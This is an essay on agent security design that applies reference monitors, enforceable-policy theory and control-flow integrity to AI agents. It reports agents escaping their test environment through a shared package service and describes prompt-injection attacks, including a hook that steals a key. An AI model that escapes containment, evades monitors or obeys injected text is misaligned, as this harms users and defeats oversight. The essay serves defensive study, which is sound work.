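# Agent architectures that force harmful plans through observable chokepoints

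## What a chokepoint is and where an agent can have one

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop by ordinary software, which carries out the actions the model requests. Agents read email, book travel, edit code and run commands, usually with the permissions of the person they work for. A reader can ignore a bad sentence from a chatbot, but deleting a file or sending a payment takes effect before anyone looks. Developers can train the model to behave well. They can also build the agent so that certain actions must pass through a chokepoint, which is a step where something outside the model can observe and stop them.

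The term "chokepoint" comes from network security, which took it from the military. *Building Internet Firewalls* (Chapman and Zwicky, 1995) applies it to the single connection between an organisation's computers and the internet. The book's section *Choke Point* defines it as a narrow channel that attackers have to use and that the defender can monitor and control. According to the same section, a firewall at the choke point is useless if an attacker can bypass it by dialling in over an unguarded phone line or coming through a partner company that has its own connection.

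### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the ordinary software around the model. *SkVM* (2026) places the harness between the model and the operating environment, and the model has no direct contact with the outside world.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that connects the model and the harness. The harness sends the model the conversation so far, along with a description of each available tool and its arguments. The model produces text whose structure shows whether it is an answer for the user or a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the function, adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call.

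*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) shows real messages from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests the "shell" tool and supplies a command to print the file, along with the folder to run the command in. Codex runs the command and appends the file's text to the conversation under the same call identifier, and the model continues from there. One user request can lead to hundreds of such calls.

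The harness can also refuse to run a tool call. The small harness built in *From Prompt to Harness* (2026) checks every tool name and the form of every argument before running anything. If one response contains a call to an unknown tool followed by a valid call, the harness rejects the first, runs the second, and reports both outcomes to the model. Refusals are therefore an ordinary part of the loop, and the model responds to one by trying something else.

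Costa and colleagues also describe the loop mathematically. They treat the model as a function from a list of messages and tools to either a tool call or a reply. A tool is a function that takes the current state of the stored data and some arguments, and returns a new state and a text result. The state appears only in the definition of a tool, so the model's output changes nothing until the harness runs a call. But the definition doesn't limit how much a single call can change, and a tool that runs arbitrary commands can change anything its permissions allow.

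### Three questions

A step in this loop is a chokepoint for a given kind of action if every action of that kind must pass through it, and an observer there can tell what the action is and can stop it in time.

Codex's sandbox, a set of restrictions on file and network access, covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Bolin notes that tools from MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer agents extra functions through a shared protocol, have to enforce their own limits. The sandbox is therefore a chokepoint for commands that go through the shell tool, but it is a chokepoint for writing to disk only if no other tool writes to disk. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every action of a given kind pass through the check. They also require that the checking component resist tampering and be small enough to verify.

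An observer may handle every request and still be unable to tell what a request means. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this the semantic gap. People write rules such as "do not share sensitive data", but software can enforce them only on a command, a file path or a network request. None of these shows which data is sensitive or whether this recipient should have it.

A chokepoint differs from a log in timing, since a record that someone reads the next morning may help an investigation but cannot stop the action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes mediation, in which a component evaluates each action and usually lets it proceed, from enforcement, in which the component blocks, modifies or reverses it. The time available to intervene depends on the action. An email cannot be recalled once sent, whereas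 a change made to a copy of a file can wait for a decision.

### One task, four places

*Kairos* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) introduces its monitor with an example. Alice asks a coding assistant to set up a software repository, the folder that holds a project's code and its history. The assistant finds and follows a set-up guide controlled by an attacker, Eve. The guide calls for a pre-commit hook, a script that runs automatically whenever someone records a change to the code. Many projects have such hooks, often to check formatting, but this one tries to send Alice's private key to Eve.

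**Written reasoning.** Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they act. A reader might see the assistant note that the guide requires a hook and that it will create the file next. Of the four places, this is the earliest and the one where a purpose is most likely to show. During a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, one of them wrote that its attack on another company was "potentially outside intended scope", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Who can read the reasoning varies. Codex, for example, receives a summary and an encrypted block that only the model provider's servers can decrypt. A model can also do some of its thinking without writing it down, so an action doesn't have to pass through the text. Researchers measure how much thinking a model can do this way as "opaque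 serial depth".

Codex also has a tool that the model uses to record its plan. For Alice's task, the plan might be to copy the repository, read the guide, install the dependencies, run the tests and commit. An observer sees the intended steps together, before most of them happen. The plan doesn't include the hook, because the assistant has not read the guide yet. If the harness only displays the plan, the omission has no effect. If the harness refuses every call that departs from the plan, it blocks the hook without anyone having to work out what the script does, but it also blocks harmless unplanned hooks.

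At the **tool call**, the observer sees the exact request to write a file, including its path and the full text of the script. Nothing has happened yet, so the harness can still refuse. The next call, a command to commit the changes, looks more routine, but it triggers the hook. The hook then reads the key and opens a network connection without making a tool call, so a check on tool calls misses both actions. Hempel and colleagues make this criticism of defences built into the harness in general. Those defences cover the interface through which the agent declares its actions, but a script that the agent writes and runs acts outside that interface.

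**The outside effect.** The last place is the edge of the environment the agent runs in, such as a virtual machine. A monitor there receives file operations and network requests, each with a direction, a target and some content, whether a tool call or a script produced them. In Alice's case, the monitor first detects the assistant writing a hook, which could be legitimate at that point. Kairos holds the write in a provisional copy of the folder and lets the assistant continue. When the commit runs the hook, the hook tries to send the key, and the monitor's policy refuses the request. A separate decision-maker then uses that evidence to discard the hook, so it never reaches Alice's real folder.

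The closer the monitoring point is to an action's effect, rather than to the agent's reasoning, the less an observer learns about why the agent is acting, but the more certain they can be that the action passes through that point. Which matters more depends on what has gone wrong inside the agent.

### A misled model and a model with its own aim

Alice's assistant is honestly doing what it believes is its job, but Eve has tampered with its instructions. This is prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a form of social engineering in which a third party misleads the model. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to language models working directly on text, with no formal way to tell instructions from data. An injection is direct if it arrives in the user's own message and indirect if it arrives in a web page, file or email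 that the agent reads while working. Indirect injections are harder to resist. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with an average of 3.77% of indirect ones (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 2026). Newer models have come out since.

Researchers usually assume a capable attacker. In the standard version, described in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), the attacker controls at least one source that the agent reads, knows how the defence works and can keep adjusting the text, but does not control the model's weights or the component that enforces the rules. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filtering inputs is not enough against such an attacker, and that designers should limit the damage a fooled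 model can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will lie convincingly.

The other threat is that, without any involvement from Eve, a model may itself pursue something harmful, or pursue an ordinary goal by means its users would forbid. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes a model built for long tasks that, in limited internal use, took unwanted actions that none of the company's existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access to it. The agents in the July 2026 incident were trying to score well on a test, and no outsider was directing them. It matters little for the design of a chokepoint whether the motive is malice or excessive persistence, because in both cases the action starts with the model, and the model has a reason to look for a way around whatever blocks it.

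A defence that assumes the model is trustworthy can work well when outside text misleads the model, but poorly when the harmful idea is the model's own. Costa and colleagues trust the model and the user's messages, and distrust only data that outsiders could have altered. Their system labels each piece of data by origin and forbids consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the conversation. This is a sound defence against Eve's guide. If the harmful idea comes from the model, however, every document in the conversation may be trustworthy, so the rule about untrusted text is never triggered. Rules about secrecy would still provide some protection.

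In Kairos, Hempel and colleagues separate confinement, the guarantee that effects leave the environment only through the monitor, from authorization, the decision about which effects to let through. To authorize an effect, Kairos compares the values in it with values the agent has read earlier, such as the text of Alice's key. This assumes that the agent does not deliberately disguise those values. A misled model has no particular reason to disguise them, though an injected instruction could cause it to. If the agent does disguise them, Hempel and colleagues claim only confinement. The monitor still handles every effect, but it cannot be relied on to recognise the bad ones.

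*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) measures the difference in a simulation with 13 tasks. Two prompt-based defences, marking untrusted text and running a detector over it, together cut the success rate of a single disguised injection from 63% to 7%. The same defences failed every time with a fully compromised model, which always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a library. With the same compromised model, a strict monitor outside the model, which tied permitted actions to the user's task, let some unauthorized action through in 23% of episodes but never a severe one. These were misuses of permitted actions, such as putting a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. The failure of the prompt-based defences follows largely from the assumption that the model always obeys the attacker. The monitor's result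 is more informative, but a fixed library of attacks is a milder test than a capable model searching for its own way past the monitor.

The three questions therefore get harder when the model is the adversary. Every route must pass through the chokepoint, not just the usual one, because the agent may look for an alternative. The observer has to recognise actions that the agent may have disguised. Written reasoning, which is very informative about a misled model, can no longer be taken at face value because the model under suspicion wrote it.

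### How AgentDojo scores a defence

Most of the published figures concern the misled model, and many come from one benchmark, AgentDojo. Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings (office work, Slack, travel booking and banking) with 97 ordinary user tasks. They paired each task with each attacker's goal in the same setting, for a total of 629 security cases. In a banking case, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill while text planted in the data tells it to send as much money as possible to the attacker. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts and inboxes for whether the user's task and the attacker's goal were completed. The researchers didn't use a language model as the judge because an injection might fool it too.

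The two most important measures are attack success, the share of security cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks it completes when there is no attack. They need to be considered together because a harness that refused every call would have zero attack success but be useless. As a baseline, Hempel and colleagues measured an undefended agent running GPT-4.1 at 47.0% attack success and 82.7% benign utility.

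A low attack success rate applies only to the attacks the testers ran, and a determined attacker may write better ones. AgentDojo's tools are simulated objects in memory, so Hempel and colleagues had to translate each simulated call into the kind of event their monitor would normally receive. Their scores therefore measure the monitor's decisions but not the virtual machine's isolation. Every attacker's goal in the benchmark reaches the agent as planted text, so even a perfect score would not show how the monitor handles a model with a harmful aim of its own.

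## The reference monitor and the rules it can enforce

Security engineers have worked on containing hostile programs for more than fifty years. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and many of them would write and run their own programs on it. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the findings of an expert panel that studied the problem. Commercial systems could not keep a determined user from seizing control of the machine, the panel found, because their designers had guarded only against accidents. The panel recommended building future systems around a reference monitor.

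### Anderson's three requirements

A reference monitor checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The list can take the form of a table, with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson sets three requirements for the hardware and software that do the checking:

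- They must be tamper-proof.
- They must run on every attempt.
- They must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

If a program can alter the monitor, the monitor's checks can't be relied on. If some programs run unchecked, they become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. And if the monitor is too large to analyse, nobody can tell whether it runs every time and decides correctly. Trying to break into the system can't replace this analysis. Every known attempt by "tiger teams", groups of testers who did this, had succeeded, but Anderson points out that even a failed attempt would have left the system's security unknown, because the result depends so much on who is on the team. Benchmark scores for agents have the same limitation.

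Anderson applies the requirements to a real system, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register keeps each user's program inside its own area of memory, which is a kind of reference monitor. But to read or write data on other devices, the program has to call the operating system, most of which runs with the register's check switched off, so the check doesn't run every time. If the operating system is counted as the monitor, the monitor has 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and nobody can analyse it completely. Testers had also broken into the system several times, so it wasn't tamper-proof either.

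The panel was more hopeful about a machine that only answered database queries, which it thought could be reasonably secure on existing hardware if the monitor checked every query, users could not write programs, and nobody had planted a hidden entry in the underlying software. An agent with a few narrow tools is similar to a user of such a system, and giving the agent a shell is like letting that user write programs.

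In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, complete mediation, extends Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run. It requires a check on every access to every object, including during startup, failure recovery and shutdown. The system also needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request. If the system remembers an earlier decision to save time, it has to update that decision when permissions change. These details matter for agents because they often resume from saved sessions and act on approvals that a user gave some time ago.

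Another of the principles, least privilege, gives each program only the permissions its job requires. A monitor that checks every request still allows whatever its policy permits, so a narrow policy limits the damage an agent can do by misusing permitted actions. Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend refusing requests by default. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, which someone soon notices, but a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may never be noticed in normal use.

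Saltzer and Schroeder show how hardware can protect a monitor from the programs it checks. A register holds the start and length of the memory area that a program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. To prevent a hostile program from loading a wider range into the register, the hardware allows loading only when a "privileged" bit is on. A program can turn on the bit only with an instruction that also hands control to the supervisor, the trusted part of the operating system, at an entry point that the supervisor's designers chose, so the program never runs its own code with the bit on.

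*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), named after a processor's most privileged mode, argues that today's coding agents have no such boundary inside them. Whether the model is following the user or a downloaded file, its output runs with the user's full authority unless an external sandbox or approval prompt restricts it. Li and colleagues looked in agents for 116 mechanisms described in operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 were missing, most of them protections.

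The researchers then tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. The access checks were in individual tools, so the shell could still write a file that the file tool had refused to write, which is a failure of complete mediation. When resuming a saved session, all three agents also accepted a forged entry in the conversation as a message from the user, which is a failure of tamper resistance. A rule that exists only in the model's prompt fails all three of Anderson's requirements, since the model has to apply the rule and outside text can cause the model to ignore it. These experiments tested whether each boundary held and did not measure how often an attacker would succeed.

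### The model as an untrusted program

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The argument depends on leaving the model out of the trusted computing base, the parts of a system whose failure would break its security. That base contains the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor. The paper makes no assumption about the model's behaviour, so the security argument should hold whether the model is honest, misled or pursuing an aim of its own.

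The model may also attack the trusted computing base. An operating system has to handle any request from a hostile program, however malformed, and according to the paper, every interface that an agent can reach must meet the same standard. A bug in how the monitor interprets a file path therefore counts as a security hole, even if no ordinary task triggers it.

Tools generally stay outside the trusted computing base too, except for any part that enforcement depends on. This exception can be large. Codex leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits, so each server is part of the trusted computing base for the actions it offers. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a design for systems in which agents delegate work to one another, trusts an identity provider, a component that makes decisions, a gateway that enforces them, the signed policy, an approval service and an audit store. Together, these are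 a lot to verify.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows the reference monitor to span several enforcement points, such as a gateway for tool calls and a proxy for network traffic, provided that together they check every security-relevant action before it happens. This suits agents, which act through many kinds of interface. It also means that someone has to show that every such action passes through at least one of these points, which can't be done by testing each point separately.

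The paper concludes that containment can work if designers apply the principles across the whole boundary, including shared services. It considers the objection that a sufficiently capable model will find a way out of anything, which the July 2026 incident at OpenAI seems to support. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared software package service and got it to make outside requests for them. They also used it to communicate between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate. The paper attributes the incident to incomplete mediation and excessive privilege.

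That diagnosis is convincing, but it answers only part of the objection. Once containment depended on the package service, the service was part of the trusted computing base. A large general-purpose service is hard to reconcile with Anderson's third requirement, and the paper concedes that building and validating containment is difficult in such cases. A capable model adds to the difficulty because it may find an overlooked path before the designers do.

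Even a perfect monitor can't make up for a bad policy. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) notes that the idea of a reference monitor doesn't determine which approvals or evidence an action should require. Someone has to write those rules, and there are useful rules that no monitor can enforce.

### Rules for a monitor that can only watch and halt

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which rules can be enforced by a monitor that watches a program step by step and halts it when the next step would break a rule. Firewalls and most operating-system protections are monitors of this kind. The monitor's decisions can depend on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances.

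Schneider represents a run as a finite or infinite sequence of steps, and a policy as a condition on the set of all runs a program could produce. A monitor can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. First, it must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, a partial run may fail the test only if every continuation fails too, because the monitor can't observe future steps and must stop a failing partial run even if a later step would have put things right. Third, every run that fails must do so within a finite number of steps, because the monitor has to act at some definite moment.

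Rules that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some specified bad thing never happens. In symbols, a rule *P*, understood as the set of runs that obey it, is a safety property if

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀τ : σ[..*i*]τ ∉ *P*

In words, if a run σ breaks the rule, then for some *i* its first *i* steps already break it, and no continuation τ can undo the violation. "Never open this file" is a safety property, because opening the file breaks the rule permanently. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because an unanswered request might still be answered later. "Safety" has only this technical meaning here, so a run can satisfy every safety property in a policy and still do harm that nobody thought to forbid.

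Schneider describes such rules with security automata, simple machines that read a run one step at a time and keep track of a state. One of the examples forbids sending messages after reading a file. If the rule covers only secret files, the automaton needs two states:

| State | The agent reads a secret file | The agent sends something out | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Allow, switch to Exposed | Allow | Allow |
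| Exposed | Allow | Halt | Allow |

In the set-up task that Alice gave her coding assistant, suppose the monitor can see the hook's file reads and network connections as well as the tool calls. The automaton starts in Clean. The assistant requests a copy of the repository over the network. This counts as sending, which the automaton allows from Clean. The automaton stays in Clean when the assistant reads the set-up guide. When the hook reads Alice's private key, the automaton allows the read but switches to Exposed. The hook then tries to contact Eve's server. The automaton has no permitted move for sending from Exposed, so the monitor stops the run before the key gets out.

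The automaton would also have stopped the assistant from sending the finished code to Alice's own company, because its state records only whether the agent has read a secret, not which secret or whether the outgoing message contains it. A designer can add states to record more, and a policy can combine several automata, because parallel monitors enforce all their rules at once. If one gateway checks file reads and another checks network traffic, they have to share the automaton's state. Otherwise the network gateway has no record that the agent has read the key.

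Schneider warns that an automaton enforces the intended rule only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending, some of which may be obscure. In one attack analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, an agent leaked data through a network diagnostic command that its developers had exempted from approval. Covering only the common ways of sending helps against a misled model, but less against one that searches for a way the rule doesn't cover.

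Developers of agents have begun to write rules that more closely describe what agents do. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) puts its monitor where the agent calls its tools. Its rules refer to model calls, messages between agents, and tool calls, and they can take into account which approvals led to an action. This makes the rules easier to relate to a user's wishes, though the monitor still doesn't observe what scripts do.

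### Refusing, and holding actions back

Schneider's monitor ends the program at the first violation, whereas an agent's harness usually refuses the call and lets the agent carry on. This doesn't increase the range of rules that can be enforced, as Schneider notes, but it does change what happens next. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) compared 389 runs of an agent with and without a gate that used a small language model to judge each call. In 34 of them the attack succeeded only without the gate, and in 5 only with it. Ray takes the 5 as evidence that blocking changed the agent's later behaviour. Developers therefore can't predict how well a gate will perform just by replaying old runs and counting the calls it would have blocked.

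A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also withhold an action and release it later. *More Enforceable Security Policies* (Bauer, Ligatti and Walker, 2002) proposed monitors that suppress and insert actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the theory to programs that may never stop. In the 2005 paper, a monitor must be sound, meaning that the actions it lets out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves any run that already obeyed the rule. Without transparency, a monitor could satisfy most rules by blocking everything.

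Edit automata are more powerful than monitors that can only halt a program. Suppose the rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. When the program tries to pay, a monitor that can only halt it must either allow a payment that may never be confirmed or stop a run that might have been fine. An edit automaton lets the program continue as if the payment had gone through, but holds the payment back. It releases the payment and the confirmation together once the program confirms, so nobody outside ever sees an unconfirmed payment. Databases use the same method to make sure that a transaction takes effect completely or not at all.

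The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. A rule is a renewal property if an endless run is acceptable exactly when it keeps reaching points at which everything so far is acceptable. At each of these points, the monitor can release the actions it has held. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about transactions. The rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens is not a renewal property, because a program could always open a new file before closing the last one. Each file would eventually close, but they would never all be closed at the same time, so the monitor could never release the actions it held.

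For agents, the monitor's main difficulty is pretending that an action has happened. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, see what the program does with the reply and then decide whether to send it, because no reply will come until the email has been sent. The same applies whenever the agent needs an answer from an outside system before it can continue. Changes to files are much easier to hold back, because the agent can work with a provisional copy, as it does in Kairos.

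Ray works out which rules a gate can still enforce when no action can be held back. The gate has to decide on each irreversible action before it happens, using only the history of earlier actions and the answers to certain fixed questions about the new one. Ray proves that, if those answers are always correct, the gate can enforce exactly the safety properties for which it has enough memory. Again, it cannot enforce the payment rule. Ray's result is close to Schneider's and applies to any agent that sends email or moves money directly.

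### Actions that a monitor can see but not prevent

Schneider had noticed that some safety properties are unenforceable too. A rule might forbid making anyone wait more than ten seconds for a resource. The violation occurs at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) added this limit to the theory by dividing actions into those a monitor can control and those it can only observe.

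They compare two rules. The first forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. The monitor can't prevent the failure or the passing of time, but it can observe both and refuse any login that comes too soon, so it can enforce the rule. The second requires a delivery within three time units of every request. If time runs out with no delivery, the step that breaks the rule is a tick of the clock, which the monitor can observe but not prevent. Both rules are safety properties in Schneider's sense, but they differ in whether the monitor can prevent the step that completes the violation.

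Basin and colleagues show that a monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three conditions hold. First, every run that breaks the rule must contain an initial stretch after which compliance is impossible, and that stretch must end in an action the monitor can prevent, not just observe. Second, it must be possible to compute which partial runs can still comply. Third, the rule must allow doing nothing at the start.

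Whether an action is controllable depends partly on where the monitor is. In Alice's case, a monitor on tool calls can refuse the commit that triggers the hook, but only a monitor at the edge of the virtual machine can refuse the hook's network connection. The monitor at the edge can therefore enforce the rule "never contact an unknown server" by refusing only the forbidden connections, while the monitor on tool calls would have to refuse every call that might lead to one.

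A monitor can use actions it can't control as warnings. It can't stop a stranger from emailing the user, but it can record that the agent has read the email and refuse certain actions from then on. It can use a model's written reasoning in the same way. The monitor doesn't have to prevent the model from writing down a harmful intention if it can read the text before the next tool call and refuse that call.

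The theory can also help people check a policy before they use it. Basin and colleagues show that a computer can always determine whether a rule is enforceable if the rule is written as an automaton with a fixed number of states, though the calculation may be slow. No general method exists for automata with an unlimited stack for memory. Ray finds a similar boundary for spending limits and quotas. If the counters in a set of rules only go up, and each rule compares one counter with a fixed limit, a program can determine whether the rules will ever block anything. No program can determine this in general if the rules use two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero. Besides being easier to read, a simpler policy language therefore lets its users find out in advance that a rule does nothing.

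### Harmful plans made of acceptable steps

A harmful plan may consist of steps that would each be fine alone, such as reading a customer list and sending an email. A monitor that checks each action separately will allow both, but an automaton with memory can forbid the combination. *Bounded Agents* has rules that prohibit certain pairs of actions within one session, and it extends them to longer sequences. Ray gives the example of a daily limit on transfers to any one recipient. The monitor keeps a daily total for each recipient and refuses any transfer that would exceed the limit, so splitting a large payment into small ones doesn't get around it.

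Rules like these catch only the combinations that someone foresaw. A hundred kinds of action make 4,950 pairs, and far more sequences of three or four. The monitor must also keep its record of actions long enough to detect a combination. The design in *Bounded Agents* assumes that an adversary can't operate across sessions, but Li and colleagues point out that many agents keep notes from one session to the next. A plan could then continue in a session where the monitor has no record of the earlier steps. An injected instruction that got into the notes might exploit this, and a model with a long-term aim of its own would have a reason to try.

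In other cases the evidence comes too late. Suppose an agent sends a contract to a supplier's usual address, and an hour later the supplier reports that someone has taken over the account. Up to the moment of sending, this run is identical to one in which the account was secure, so a monitor that never interferes with harmless runs has to let both messages through. The rule "Never send a contract to a hijacked account" is therefore unenforceable for the reason Basin and colleagues identify. The monitor can only observe the event that exposes the violation, and that event comes after the message has been sent.

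If the work can wait, the designer can delay the message for an hour. Otherwise the designer needs a stricter rule, such as requiring the supplier to confirm by telephone before the agent sends any contract. Schneider shows that a monitor enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, so this substitution is always valid. However, a stricter rule also holds up harmless messages, and the strictest possible rule would block every action.

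Rules about information flow raise a different problem, because whether an action leaks information depends on what the assistant would have done if that information had been different. For example, an assistant might read a confidential plan for layoffs and then book a meeting room for forty people. If it would have booked the same room whatever the plan said, an outsider learns nothing from the booking. If it would have booked a room for five under a different plan, an outsider could infer something about the size of the layoffs. The assistant's actual run is the same in both cases, so a monitor that sees only that run can't distinguish them.

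*On Hyperproperty Verification, Quantifier Alternations, and Games under Partial Information* (2025) traces the study of such rules to Clarkson and Schneider, who named them hyperproperties in 2008. A typical one requires that any two runs with the same public input produce the same output, whatever the secret input was. No test on single runs can replace this rule. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) observes that a system with only one possible run always satisfies a rule of this type, because that run can only be compared with itself. If a test on single runs could capture the rule, every run would therefore have to pass it, and so would every system, including the ones that leak.

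A monitor can still enforce a stricter rule, such as the two-state automaton that blocks all outgoing messages once the agent has read a secret. If booking a room counts as sending a message, this rule prevents the leak but also blocks bookings that would have revealed nothing. *Local Allow, Global Deny* considers rules that forbid information the agent had no authority to use from influencing what it discloses. It proves that no monitor of single runs can catch every violation of these rules without also raising such false alarms.

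Information-flow labels, which tag data with its origin, can make the blocking more selective. The monitor then stops only output that contains data from a secret source, though it still raises some false alarms. But if the labels follow only copied data, the monitor misses the room booking, because the assistant took the plan into account without copying anything from it. The cautious alternative is to assume that everything the model has read may have influenced what it writes. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, this is currently the only safe assumption about a language model, and it soon puts nearly every label on nearly every output.

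## Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data

A rule against harmful combinations of actions catches only the combinations its author foresaw. A harness can also list the actions the current task needs and refuse everything else. If that list is complete before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written, the outsider's text can't add to it. Control-flow integrity is a similar defence in ordinary software against attackers who try to take over a running program.

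### Control-flow integrity

A running program constantly jumps from one piece of code to another. Many jumps have a fixed destination, but others read theirs from memory, so an attacker who overwrites that memory can send the program somewhere its developers never intended. In a buffer overflow, for example, the attacker's message is too long for its allotted space, and the excess overwrites neighbouring data.

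*Control-Flow Integrity* (Abadi, Budiu and colleagues, 2005) showed how to fix a program's permitted jumps in advance. A tool analyses the program and produces a control-flow graph, which records where each jump may legitimately go. Jumps with a fixed destination only need to be compared with the graph once. For the others, the tool puts a number at each legitimate destination and adds code that checks, just before each jump, whether the destination holds the expected number. If it doesn't, the program stops.

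The paper's example is a sorting function that receives the address of a comparison function, either "less than" or "greater than". Both comparison functions carry the number 17, and the sorting function checks for 17 before calling either. This stops an attacker from swapping in the address of a function that deletes files. But the attacker can still swap "less than" for "greater than" and reverse the order of the list, because the graph permits both functions.

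The method is meant to withstand an attacker who can change anything in the program's data memory at any time. It assumes that the numbers appear nowhere else in the code, that the program can't modify its code, and that it can't run data as code. A separate verifier confirms that the numbers and checks are in place, so nobody has to trust the much more complicated tool that inserted them.

On standard benchmarks, the checks slowed programs by 16% on average and 45% at worst. The researchers examined several well-known attacks by hand and found that the checks would have stopped all of them except the Nimda worm and a few similar attacks. In those, a program misread a piece of text and launched a command shell by a route that the graph allowed. *How to Secure Existing C and C++ Software* (2025) still recommends control-flow integrity, combined with protection for the memory that holds a function's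 arguments and return address.

### Where the analogy with agents holds

A prompt injection attacker also controls data and wants to turn it into actions. The agent's plan can serve as the graph, and the harness can check each tool call against it. The ban on modifying code also applies to the plan, which nothing the agent reads may change once execution starts.

A processor can mark an area of memory as data and block it from running as code. This protection has no counterpart inside a language model, because any text the model reads can affect what it writes next. Nobody can compute a graph of the sentences that may legitimately follow a prompt.

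*Prompt Control-Flow Integrity* (Ul Alam, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tries to give the prompt some structure of this kind. Its gateway ranks the parts of a prompt by source, with the system's instructions at the top and retrieved documents at the bottom. It blocks a request if a lower-ranked part contains a forbidden phrase, such as an order to disregard earlier instructions, and it strips out text that imitates a higher-ranked source. In the researchers' own benchmark, it intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests. But it works from a fixed list of patterns, and an attacker can choose other words. Ul Alam and colleagues describe control-flow integrity as an inspiration for their design and say the theory doesn't transfer directly.

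Tool calls suit the analogy better because each is a separate, well-defined request that the harness can check against a list. But a compiled program already exists when the tool analyses it, whereas an agent has no program until a model writes a plan for the task, and that plan can be no more trustworthy than the model.

The harness also has to enforce the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) describes a common design in which one component writes a plan and passes it to a general-purpose executor, which chooses its own steps one at a time. Nothing in this design makes the executor follow the plan, so the plan isn't a chokepoint.

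### Four patterns for one email

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) starts from the principle that untrusted text must not be able to trigger any consequential action once an agent has read it. The paper accepts that an agent built this way can't do every task. In one example, a user asks an assistant with access to email and a calendar to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The calendar is untrusted because anyone who can send the user an invitation can put text in it.

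The most restrictive of their patterns is the action selector. The model translates the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions that the developers wrote beforehand, and never sees the result. For this request, the developers would need to have written an action that emails a day's calendar to a chosen contact. A hostile calendar entry would appear in John's email like any other entry but couldn't influence the assistant, because the model never reads it. But the developers have to anticipate every kind of request, and a file assistant built this way loses most of the model's ability to find files from a vague description.

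The plan-then-execute pattern fixes the tool calls before any results come back to the model. To email John about today's calendar, for example, the model first plans one call that reads the calendar and another that writes an email to John's address, with the body still blank. The harness refuses any other call, so a hostile calendar entry can't add a call or change the recipient. However, the model writes the body after reading the calendar, so the entry can change the email's text in any way, such as by adding a false request in the user's name. The pattern also gives no protection if the attacker's text is in the user's request itself, perhaps because the user pasted it from a website.

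Beurer-Kellner and colleagues credit the dual LLM pattern to Willison. It uses a privileged model, which can call tools but never receives untrusted text, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output under a name and gives the privileged model only that name. To send the schedule, the privileged model requests the calendar, has the quarantined model format it, and requests an email to John with the named result as the body. The software inserts the actual text when it makes the call. A hostile entry can manipulate only the quarantined model, so it can again change the body of the email but not the recipient or the sequence of calls.

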